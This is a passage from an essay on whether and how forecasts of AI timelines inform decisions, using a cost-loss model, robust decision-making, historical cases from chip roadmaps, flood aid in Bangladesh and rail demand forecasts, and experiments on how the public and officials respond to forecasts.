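The model assumes that there is still time to act. As *Predictability past predictability present* points out about weather, a forecast's value depends on our ability to reduce the harm as well as on the information it contains. Suppose the planning period is five years, the capability is equally likely to arrive in any year, and the safeguards take two years to build. There is then a 40% chance that the capability arrives before the safeguards are ready, so they would prevent only 60% of the expected loss. The effective ratio rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the lab shouldn't start building even after a warning. If the lab could cut the lead time to six months, the ratio would fall to 0.33 and the same forecast would be useful again. Shortening lead times may well add more to the value of AI forecasts than improving the forecasts would.

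The lab can also wait and decide later. Suppose the capability has a 6% chance of arriving in the first year, and that after a year the lab will know whether it is coming and can build safeguards at once. Waiting costs 0.06 × 100 + 0.24 × 30 = $13.2 million on average, compared with $30 million for building now. But if the lab learns nothing new during the year, or learns it too late to build anything, it has taken the risk without any benefit. Waiting is more attractive when a choice can't be undone. A lab can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it should demand stronger evidence to release them than to delay the release.

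The base rate for AGI is itself a forecast, whereas a weather service knows its base rate from decades of records. If s were really 0.1 instead of 0.3, with H and F unchanged, the useful range would be 0.06 to 0.18. The lab with a ratio of 0.3, which gained the most in the original example, would then do better to ignore the forecaster. This seems to me the most serious limit on using the model for AI, so the figures above illustrate how a forecast can have value rather than estimate that value.

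Publishing the forecast may also change s, and a warning that prompted people to prevent the event would count as a false alarm. The model also averages over many occasions, but a lab may face a given catastrophe only once and not survive it.

### Whether timelines change what anyone should do

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on frontier AI development. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that most timeline updates "simply are not decision-relevant if you have a strong intervention". Elmore accepted that a good timeline estimate can inform one's own work and help with outreach. But Elmore argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, and that a plan that depends on every small change in the forecasts is probably a poor one.

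In the cost-loss model, whether a forecast can change a decision depends on the ratio of the cost of a precaution to the loss it would prevent. For someone who thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe and that a pause would do little harm by comparison, the ratio is close to zero, and no plausible timeline would change the decision. For a developer who thinks that a pause would destroy most of AI's benefits, the ratio is high, and even a short timeline might not change the decision. A better forecast wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about costs and losses. It could change the mind of someone in between, who thinks that a pause would do serious harm but would be worth it if the danger were close.

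Miles Brundage had argued more broadly, while working on policy at OpenAI, that differences within a reasonable range of AGI timelines seldom matter, though a timeline of one year and a timeline of a hundred years call for different actions. *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* lists tasks that are urgent on almost any timeline, such as better risk assessment, coordination between developers and a start on serious regulation. Brundage and colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022, but found that knowing this "didn't help us prepare *that* much". They still had to analyse each system once it existed and persuade people who had ignored the earlier forecasts.

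One reply to Brundage was that some projects are expensive enough for the probability to matter. Suppose a project would prevent a $100 million loss, but only if AGI arrives in the next ten years. A funder can justify spending up to $10 million on it if the chance of that is 10%, and up to $20 million if it is 20%. Brundage conceded that decisions to fund a preferred AI lab or buy chips could be sensitive to timelines in this way. Brundage later changed position on the broader question too, after concluding that most policymakers won't act unless they think a situation is urgent. That makes timelines useful for justifying action, but it doesn't show that the right policy depends on them.

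Timelines matter more to people who are choosing between projects that pay off at different times. *Timelines to what?*, an essay in the newsletter of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes someone choosing between starting a policy job in January 2027 and first taking a two-year master's degree. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equal, because the job gives seven years of work and the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the impact.

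The essay then replaces the single date with a distribution of when the most important decisions about AI will be made: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The job now scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and the degree scores (25 + 20) × 1.4 = 63. Finally, the essay weights each period by how much difference one person can make in it, counting work before 2029 three times as heavily because fewer people are working on the problem now and the situation is easier to understand. Once the weights are rescaled to add up to 100%, the job scores about 87 and the degree about 60.

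The essay says the weights may be "totally wrong", but the job wins even with a weight well below three. Work before 2029 only has to be worth more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years, since 1.2 × 15 + 45 = 63. The decision depends mostly on a judgement about leverage, meaning how much someone's effort can achieve in each period, and a more accurate date for AGI wouldn't provide that judgement.

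Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes that judgement. This rough research note compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Some projects are useful only on some of these timelines. Supporting candidates for junior political office is worthwhile if they have time to rise, while detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI research is automated by 2027.

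Forethought estimates that if people avoid losing control to AI, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a faster transition is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. Someone who could cut the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case might need to cut it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once may well manage this, but that funders probably have more leverage in the 2035 case, because new organisations need time before they can use much money. The estimates are speculative, but if they are roughly right, people with the same timeline should plan for different dates depending on their role.

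Elmore and Brundage seem right about basic safety work but wrong about how to divide a budget or plan a career. Even in those decisions, moving the median date by a year or two usually matters less than whether the forecast is a single date or a wide distribution.

### Planning without agreeing on the odds

Some planners try to avoid relying on a forecast. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) criticises the "predict-then-act" approach, in which people first agree on a forecast and then choose the best policy for it. When nobody knows the odds, this can lead to gridlock because people can't agree on a forecast, or to overconfident plans that fail when the forecast is wrong. Mengesha describes an alternative called robust decision-making, in which planners test strategies against hundreds of plausible futures and look for those that do acceptably well in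 most of them.

A small example with three futures shows how this works. The figures are invented costs in millions of dollars, including any damage.

| Strategy | Capability arrives in 2028 | Arrives in 2035 | Does not arrive by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build all safeguards now | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Prepare designs and watch for signs | 50 | 35 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 |

We can compare what each strategy costs in each future with the cost of the best strategy for that future. At worst, building now costs $60 million more than the best strategy, waiting costs $70 million more, and preparing costs $20 million more. Preparing also has the lowest average cost for any probability of arrival in 2028 between about 5% and 60%, if we split the remaining probability equally between the other two futures. A forecaster who puts the probability at 10% and one who puts it at 50% could therefore support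 the same plan.

Planners who prepare and watch must decide in advance what to watch for. Mengesha proposes a public registry where labs, cloud providers and governments would file plans stating how they would respond to given scenarios and what would trigger each response. An organization loses credibility if its trigger goes off too easily, and harm builds up if the trigger goes off too late.

In RAND's advice to governments, Sarma and colleagues similarly sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. Technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs only if it arrives later. Officials who choose a policy that depends on timelines should say which timeline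 they are assuming and what would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

The report gives different advice for different areas. Security policy should respond to demonstrated capabilities and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research and training should continue whatever the timeline, because stopping and restarting is expensive. Help for displaced workers can come later, but governments need years to set up the unemployment insurance and retraining programs that would provide it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines, much of the preparation they recommend wouldn't be finished in time.

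They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. An official who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. A forecast that gave the probability with and without the policy would be more useful, even if both figures were fairly inaccurate, as long as the difference between them was about right.

Sarma and colleagues set out the common argument for assuming the shorter timeline for security, which is that preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early. If AI arrives before governments are ready, dangerous systems may be in use without safeguards. If it arrives decades later, governments still have the experts and testing facilities they paid for. But early regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers and discourage an unmeasurable amount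 of research. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that, taken to extremes, the argument "can also justify almost any level of precautionary spending".

In the cost-loss model, a $30 million precaution that would prevent a $1 trillion loss is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 0.003%. Almost any forecast would justify it, but would also justify thousands of other precautions, including some that conflict, such as pausing AI development and racing to stay ahead of a hostile government. The argument is much more convincing for testing facilities, which are cheap and useful in most futures, than for measures that would waste money if the timeline turned out to be long.

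Planning for many scenarios can hide the same problem, because the choice of scenarios partly takes the place of probabilities. A fourth future could be added to the table, in which the capability arrives in 2028 and does ten times as much damage. If building now still cost $30 million, while preparing cost $300 million and waiting cost $1 billion, preparing could turn out $270 million worse than the best choice. A planner who wants to limit the worst regret would therefore build everything immediately. The fourth future would determine the whole budget without the planner having to say how likely it was.

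A budget implies a probability even if nobody writes one down. Some critics would rather leave such probabilities out, and the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this case about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. But an official can use a probability without a reliable estimate of it. If the original three futures have relative odds of 20, 40 and 40, the fourth needs at least a 7% chance for building now to be cheaper on average than preparing. The official can ask whether 7% is believable and, if it isn't, stop paying for the fourth scenario.

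## Historical cases: chip roadmaps, disaster aid and transport planning

People in three other fields have used forecasts for purposes besides prediction long enough to see the results. Chipmakers used one to coordinate, aid agencies use them to commit to aid in advance, and railway promoters have used them to justify construction.

### Moore's law as a schedule

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of the chip industry. Moore wanted to persuade customers that integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon, would become the cheapest way to build electronics. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he recalled having only a few data points, from a single transistor in 1959 to a circuit of about sixty components that Fairchild was about to launch. The number of components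 had roughly doubled every year. Ten more doublings would multiply sixty by about a thousand, so Moore predicted chips with about 60,000 components by 1975, and the industry stayed close to that rate of growth.

In 1975 Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years, but only after about five more years of the old pace. Intel, which Moore had co-founded, was developing an unusually dense kind of memory chip that seemed likely to keep the trend going. Those chips failed because stray radiation wiped out their data, and the slowdown came at once. Mollick (2006) argues that the law looks accurate largely because people kept revising it. They also changed which chips they counted, and by the early 1980s they were leaving microprocessors off the curve in favour of memory chips, which were denser. A schedule can still be good if people update it, but we shouldn't read Moore's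 law as forty years of successful prediction.

At first, nobody used Moore's law for planning. According to Moore, the industry only gradually noticed its own pace and then deliberately tried to keep it up. In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, turned the trend into written roadmaps, which later became international.

A chipmaker can't move to a new generation of chips until its suppliers have the materials and machines ready. A firm that builds lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, needs years to develop a machine and loses money if it finishes long before its customers want it. Chip designers start work before the manufacturing process exists, so they need to know how many components will fit on a chip. The roadmaps gave all these companies the same dates. They also marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how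 to meet, which gave research funders a list of problems with deadlines.

Moore came to see his law as "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. His best evidence was that once companies recognised that a new generation of technology was arriving every three years, they began moving every two years to get ahead of their competitors. The shared schedule had started a race, and a shared date for AGI might do the same.

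The schedule also suited some companies better than others. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes Moore's law as a tool that Moore designed partly to sell chips and beat competitors. Intel depended on other companies' equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and helped set up the roadmaps. Lécuyer credits their management of the roadmaps with helping Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

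The rival view is that physics and demand set the pace, and Moore's law only described it. Smaller components made chips cheaper and faster, so any company that fell behind had higher costs and worse products, regardless of the roadmap. Growth was fastest before 1975, when there was no roadmap. It slowed when engineers had no more wasted space to remove from their designs, earlier than Moore had publicly predicted. Publishing a trend was also not enough to make it continue. Moore extrapolated the size of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, and the trend implied wafers 57 inches across by 2000. In 2006 the industry's largest were about 12 inches.

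This view explains the first decade well, but it explains the later switch from three years to two less well. Strong demand or better tools could have caused the switch, and Moore was not a neutral witness. Still, equipment makers had to know when to be ready, and they couldn't have learned that from profit alone. The roadmaps probably had little effect on whether chips improved, but more on whether the necessary parts were ready at the same time.

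How the arrangement ended fits this reading. Moore noted in 2006 that equipment costs were rising faster than the industry's revenue. By the mid-2010s only about four companies still made the most advanced logic chips, and Intel's next generation was years late. The last edition of the international roadmap appeared in 2016, and the IEEE, an engineers' association, replaced it with one covering whole computing systems. The few large manufacturers left had less use for a public schedule because they could settle dates with their suppliers directly, and a schedule could not make the remaining physical problems easier to solve.

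### Aid money tied to a flood forecast

Aid agencies usually send money after a disaster. When severe floods hit Bangladesh in 2019, cash from the United Nations' emergency fund reached people about 100 days after the peak. Under forecast-based financing, also called anticipatory action, agencies agree before the season to release money if a forecast passes a set trigger. The forecast is a commitment anchor because it determines when they must pay.

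The UN adopted a rule of this kind for Bangladesh's Jamuna River in late June 2020, about a week before it was needed. The rule book, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), set aside $5.34 million for three agencies and had two triggers:

- **Readiness, ten days ahead.** A flood model had to show a better than 50% chance that the river's flow at one measuring station would exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second over three days, which happens about once in five years. Agencies could then spend money on preparations, such as checking lists of recipients.
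- **Activation, five days ahead.** Bangladesh's flood forecasting centre had to predict that the water would rise more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The agencies could then send the cash.

The second trigger allowed for known forecast error. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, explains that floods become severe at about one metre above the danger level, when water reaches the floors of houses. Five-day forecasts were typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the planners set the trigger 15 centimetres lower, accepting some extra false alarms to miss fewer floods.

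The agencies also knew that the first trigger was unreliable. When Hassan applied it to records going back to 1987, it gave five readiness alerts, and the river reached the activation level after only two of them. The river also reached that level three times without an alert. They could tolerate this because an alert committed them mainly to preparation, and because the five-day trigger could release the money even if no alert came first. Hassan compared the alerts with river levels rather than with past five-day forecasts, so the test is weak evidence about false alarms at the second stage, when most of the money would go out.

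In 2020 the readiness alert came on 4 July. On 11 July the flood centre predicted that the river would cross the threshold on the 15th. It crossed on the 14th, the day the World Food Programme (WFP) sent more than half of its payments. Hassan found that forecasts made four or five days ahead tended to be 30 to 40 centimetres too low. The error didn't matter much, because the decision depended only on whether the water would cross the threshold. On average, the cash arrived seven days before the flood peaked in the recipients' own area.

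WFP was to pay 61,500 households about $53 each but paid only 23,434. To save time, it had hired a single mobile-money company, and it excluded households without an active account there. In *The Importance of Being Early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) compared 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment with 2,235 from the same lists that lacked an active account. Interviewers telephoned both groups 10 to 12 weeks after the payments.

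| Outcome | Households without the cash | Difference for households selected for cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | +5.7 points |
| Evacuated livestock | 17% | +3.9 points |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | −18 points |

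The last row comes from a smaller survey, in which 1,441 households recalled the flood five months later. By then the two groups no longer differed in children's meals or life satisfaction, although adults in the households that had received money were eating better.

This was not a randomised experiment. The paid households had slightly more schooling, and nobody had surveyed either group before the flood. More importantly here, Pople and colleagues compared early cash with no cash, so they couldn't show that paying before a flood is better than paying a week after it. They found hints that each extra day of warning helped, but these didn't hold up after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The best evidence that the forecast itself mattered is that more households moved people and animals before the water came, which later cash couldn't have helped them do, though the payment may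 have worked partly as a warning.

False alarms also have a low net cost, because the money still goes to very poor families if no flood comes. In the cost-loss model, this means an imperfect forecast is good enough to act on. Readiness is harder to fund. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* notes that agencies must cover some costs months ahead, with no guarantee that a forecast will ever reach the trigger.

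The agencies have kept and adjusted the arrangement. *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025), from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, records a second activation in 2024. For flash floods in April 2026, WFP combined rainfall forecasts with river levels to reduce false alarms. But a pre-set rule helps only where someone has written one that applies. PreventionWeb's *Flash floods in Bangladesh* reports that agencies activated no such protocol when the worst floods in recent memory hit the country's north-east in June 2022. Triggers can also go out of date. The Jamuna passed the 0.85-metre mark in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020, so a level meant to identify exceptional floods had become almost normal.

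### Passenger forecasts for railways and roads

A city that wants public money for a railway has to show that people will ride it, so it uses a passenger forecast to justify the funding. The people who commission the forecast often want the railway built.

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, studied 210 transport projects in 14 countries, 27 of them rail and 183 road. They compared the traffic forecast that officials had when they decided to build with actual traffic in the first year of operation.

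| | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Average actual traffic compared with forecast | 51% lower | 9.5% higher |
| Projects with traffic more than 20% below forecast | 84% | 21% |
| Projects with traffic more than 20% above forecast | 0% | 28% |

The rail figures leave out two German lines with unusually high traffic. Including them reduces the average shortfall to about 40%. Road forecasts were often badly wrong too, but the errors went in both directions. Neither kind of forecast became more accurate over the 30 years the projects covered.

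These errors affected what people built. Bangkok based its Skytrain on a forecast 2.5 times the actual number of passengers, and ended up with surplus rolling stock and platforms too long for its trains. Construction costs also tended to exceed forecasts, by an average of 45% for rail, according to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. A railway with the average error in both ridership and cost would cost about three times as much per passenger as its promoters had forecast.

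Flyvbjerg and colleagues blame much of the rail error on strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately exaggerated demand to get projects approved. They point out that rail projects usually compete harder for funds than road projects do, and that honest uncertainty should produce errors in both directions. Among the explanations they collected for errors in 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common for rail, while the main ones for roads were technical. The planning scholar Martin Wachs wrote in 1989 that the most effective planner is sometimes one who can "cloak advocacy in the guise of scientific or technical rationality".

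The explanations are the most direct evidence of intent, but some came from project managers and others from researchers, and the data don't always show which. This matters because a manager's admission of slanting a forecast is much stronger evidence than a researcher's inference from the size of the error.

Honest optimism can also produce large errors. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum. Its members had nothing to gain from misleading one another, and they expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

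Road forecasts were slightly too low on average, whereas we would expect them to be too high if optimism were the whole explanation. But optimism has more room to affect rail forecasts, because many cities are planning their first railway, while road planners can draw on years of traffic counts from similar roads. Road planners also made large honest mistakes. After the oil crises of the 1970s, Danish forecasters assumed that the fall in traffic would last, and their average error grew from 3% to 55% in a decade.

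Selection could produce the same pattern even if forecasters were neither lying nor optimistic. Suppose five proposed railways would each carry 10,000 passengers a day, and honest forecasters predict 6,000, 8,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000. The forecasts are right on average. But if the government funds only the line with the highest forecast, that line will carry 29% fewer passengers than predicted, and nobody will be able to check the other four forecasts.

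This effect could be large. If honest rail forecasts varied as much as the road forecasts did, and officials funded only the third of proposals with the most exaggerated forecasts, the average shortfall would be about 48%, assuming the errors followed a bell curve. Officials wouldn't select for exaggeration that precisely, since some high forecasts are for lines that will be busy, so selection probably explains only part of the rail error. Tougher competition for rail funding would also strengthen selection, so the competition Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite isn't by itself evidence of dishonesty.

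I think some promoters did slant their forecasts, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues go too far when they treat the size and direction of the errors as a sign of intent. Whether the errors were deliberate matters because the remedies differ. Honest planners can correct for optimism by starting from the results of similar past projects, a method called reference class forecasting. That method won't help if planners don't want an accurate number, so for those cases Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend independent review and grants that cities can spend on any kind of transport. With such grants, exaggerating the demand for rail no longer brings in extra money. None of these measures removes the effect of selection, so whoever chooses the projects should still expect the chosen ones to do worse than forecast.

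### How AI forecasting compares

Chip companies found out every two or three years whether they had kept to the schedule, and the flood centre could check a forecast within a week. Rail forecasters had to wait until a line opened, when it was too late to change the decision to build it. AI forecasters get quick feedback on some questions, such as how models will score on a test next year, but almost none on AGI.

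The older fields also had measures that people could agree on, such as the number of components on a chip, the height of a river or the number of passengers. AI has benchmarks, but Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of the leading benchmarks within two years of the tests' release, and that some test questions leak into training data. Forecasters therefore have to keep changing what they measure. This makes a forecast harder to check and easier to defend when it is failing, as happened when chipmakers changed which chips counted towards Moore's law.

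AI developers also have pre-set rules in their safety frameworks, and an if-then commitment has the same form as the flood trigger. But in Bangladesh a team led by the Red Crescent watched the forecasts, a UN fund held the money, and officials had approved the payments before the season began. An AI developer usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and it can rewrite the threshold. It also has more to lose from a false alarm, because it loses sales when it delays a model, while an unnecessary flood payment still helps a poor family.

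The incentives in AI seem closer to those in rail, because a developer can gain from a short timeline years before anyone can show that it was wrong. However, developers risk their own money when they build datacentres to match their forecasts, whereas rail promoters often risk public funds. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence would reduce the temptation to exaggerate, but if investors and journalists pay most attention to the most dramatic forecasts, the best-known timelines may still be too short even when every forecaster is honest.

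## Experiments and surveys: how people respond to forecasts

A dramatic timeline may attract more attention than a cautious one, but the attention matters only if it changes what people think or do. Randomised experiments can measure such changes.

### Changing the date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang appear to have run the only published experiment that varies the stated arrival date of advanced AI. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses, with each group given a different arrival year (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no date. Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as a universal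 basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally didn't increase people's worry or their support for these policies. Together, the three groups that read a forecast were more worried than the group that read none, but their policy preferences were no different. The university's longer account, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable than the 2026 one. That result could also be chance, because a significant effect for one date but not the other two doesn't show that the dates had different effects.

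Many participants may have expected AI that soon anyway. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that American adults surveyed in 2023 gave a median guess of two years until AGI. Someone who already expects AGI in 2025 has no reason to be alarmed by a forecast of 2026, but should find a forecast of 2060 reassuring. Short expectations therefore can't explain why the 2060 group worried more.

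The experiment was also too small to rule out modest effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be nearly six percentage points for a yes-or-no question. The experiment would probably not have detected a four-point rise in support for retraining. Still, the result counts against the idea that an early forecast date is enough to create public demand for action. Miles Brundage came to think policymakers need a sense of urgency before they act, and a politician who hopes to get that urgency from voters will probably need more than a forecast date.

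### Changing the size or the story

Forecasts of how much AI will change things have had clearer effects than forecasts of when. In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) collected 4,144 responses from full-time employees in the United States and Japan. Some read that, according to a well-known study, generative AI was expected to replace 14% of current jobs, and others read 47%. Neither group learned the source or the date. In both countries, people revised their own estimates after reading the figure.

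Japanese workers who came to expect more job replacement became more willing to use AI at work, but their American counterparts did not. The Americans instead expected weaker short-term demand for labour and thought their jobs would require less skill. The same forecast can therefore change beliefs in two countries but intentions in only one, so a change in belief is a poor guide to what people will do.

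*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an invented politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and in the pessimistic one, fewer jobs and worse conditions. Each statement also included promises of matching policies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the forecast from that of the promise.

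| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

These differences are relative to people who read no statement, 64% of whom already wanted intervention. The statements had less effect on which policies people preferred. All three, including the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution by similar amounts.

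The experiment also let participants choose a Change.org petition and follow a link to sign it. About 43% said they intended to sign, but only around 3% did. This gap suggests that political pressure for AI regulation is much weaker than support for it in polls. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered stated willingness to sign by about three percentage points, even though the balanced statement made people more likely to want government action.

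A demonstration may persuade people more than a prediction. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others (2025), who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. People also seem to worry more about present problems than predicted ones. *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, published by Neuroscience News, reports on experiments with more than 10,000 people. Stories of AI catastrophe raised participants' concern about the future, but they remained more worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation.

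### How officials revise their beliefs

Members of the public rarely make decisions such as when a ministry should open an AI office. The best evidence on people closer to such decisions comes from foreign aid. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations.

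Participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of a programme, such as cash payments to families, on school enrolment. They then saw results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, with a narrow margin of error, a wide one or none, and spread their probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville calculated how far each person had moved towards the new figure:

new belief = old belief + k × (new figure − old belief).

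Here k is the fraction of the way a person moves from their earlier estimate to a new figure, so it is 0 for someone who ignores the evidence and 1 for someone who adopts the new figure. Under the rules of probability, k should be higher when the person was unsure beforehand and lower when the new figure is imprecise. Suppose an official expects AGI in 2040, give or take five years (one standard deviation), and then reads a forecast of 2030. If the forecast has the same margin, k should be 0.5 and the official should move to 2035. If its margin is fifteen years, k should be 0.1 and the official should move only to 2039. An official who ignores the margins might move to 2035 in both cases.

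Vivalt and Coville found something like this, and found that people also tended to revise their beliefs more on good news than on bad. They estimated that after six new studies a typical participant would expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide. Under the rules of probability, the estimate would be 4.1 points and the range 3.2 points wide. Policymakers started with higher expectations than researchers and were more confident in those expectations, despite knowing less about the programmes, but they were not detectably worse at revising their beliefs.

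The evidence for the good-news effect is stronger than the evidence that people neglect margins of error, since the neglect was statistically significant in only some of the tests. Participants did respond to the margins when they divided a small real fund between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one participant's choice. Seeing wide margins cut the share for cash payments by 8.4 percentage points and raised the share for research by 5.7 points. Higher estimates of the programme's effect raised the share for cash payments by 7.1 points.

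In *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations* (2025), Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar gave American and German households professional inflation forecasts. Households were more likely to revise their expectations when the forecast seemed precise, but those who revised mostly moved about as far whether or not it did. If people respond similarly to AI timelines, a lab that gives a single year will persuade more people than one that gives an honest range, which rewards false precision. Presenting uncertainty differently could help. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more sensibly to sample sizes than to the equivalent margins of error, although an AGI forecast has no sample size to report.

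The finding about good news is harder to apply to AI. An early date for AGI is good news to an official who hopes for growth and bad news to one who fears losing control, so the same bias could push their timelines apart. Aid officials can also check their beliefs against dozens of completed studies, while officials forecasting AGI have no past arrivals to check theirs against.

Officials sometimes act on evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) studied 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors would pay their own money for research results and revised their beliefs after seeing them. When the researchers told mayors that reminder letters bring in more tax, and gave them a template letter, more municipalities sent them. The letters were cheap, already tested and ready to use, whereas a warning that AGI may arrive in 2028 doesn't come with a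 comparable action for officials to take.

### Accurate forecasts that agencies left unused

American intelligence agencies had a steady supply of numerical forecasts for a decade and hardly used them. From 2010 they ran a prediction market on their classified network, where about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts of world events. A parallel research programme, which lasted until 2015, produced the Good Judgment Project and its "superforecasters", people with unusually good records whose estimates were given more weight. According to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), finished intelligence reports cited the two programmes only about twice a year. Funding for the market ended in 2020, after no agency would take permanent responsibility for it.

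Of 25 national security professionals interviewed about the reasons, 60% mentioned bureaucratic politics, 56% a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 48% a lack of awareness that the forecasts were any good. Only 8% mentioned that the platforms were hard to use, and another 8% that their methods were hard to follow. Analysts gained nothing professionally by citing the market, and some may have feared a permanent record of their mistakes. One interviewee thought the tools' designers had set out to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another said that most major decisions don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%.

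In the cost-loss model, the difference between a 20% and a 40% forecast doesn't affect the decision of anyone whose cost-loss ratio is outside that range. Someone with a ratio of 0.3 should act at 40% but not at 20%. The agencies rarely worked out which decisions depended on such a difference. The Bangladesh flood agencies did so before the season began, and a forecast above their trigger released money without an official first having to take an interest in it.

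The crowd's superiority is also less certain than its supporters suggest. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports with the market's forecasts on the same questions. The reports used words instead of numbers, so five analysts who had not written them translated the wording into probabilities. The market was significantly more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, challenged this conclusion because the five analysts had given their own forecasts on each question before reading the reports, which could have influenced the probabilities they assigned.

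The interviews record opinions about causes, and Samotin and colleagues mostly found their interviewees through forecasting projects and academic contacts. Such people may be too quick to blame bureaucracy for ignoring a tool they like. Whatever the cause, the small number of citations shows that producing good forecasts isn't enough to make a government use them. Many interviewees thought one senior official asking for the forecasts would increase their use more than further proof of accuracy would. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that the agencies try again, this time including crowd forecasts in the briefings that officials already receive.

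### Anchoring on a repeated date

A number can influence people even when they have no reason to trust it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked for the exact percentage. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect anchoring and attributed it to people starting from the number they have just considered and adjusting it too little.

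The effect has held up well in experiments of that type. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found an average difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after correcting for unpublished failures. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who has considered a high number will give a higher answer than one who has considered a low number about 72% of the time. The effect on what people would pay or accept for something is smaller. *Anchoring in economics* combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect, weaker than early experiments had suggested.

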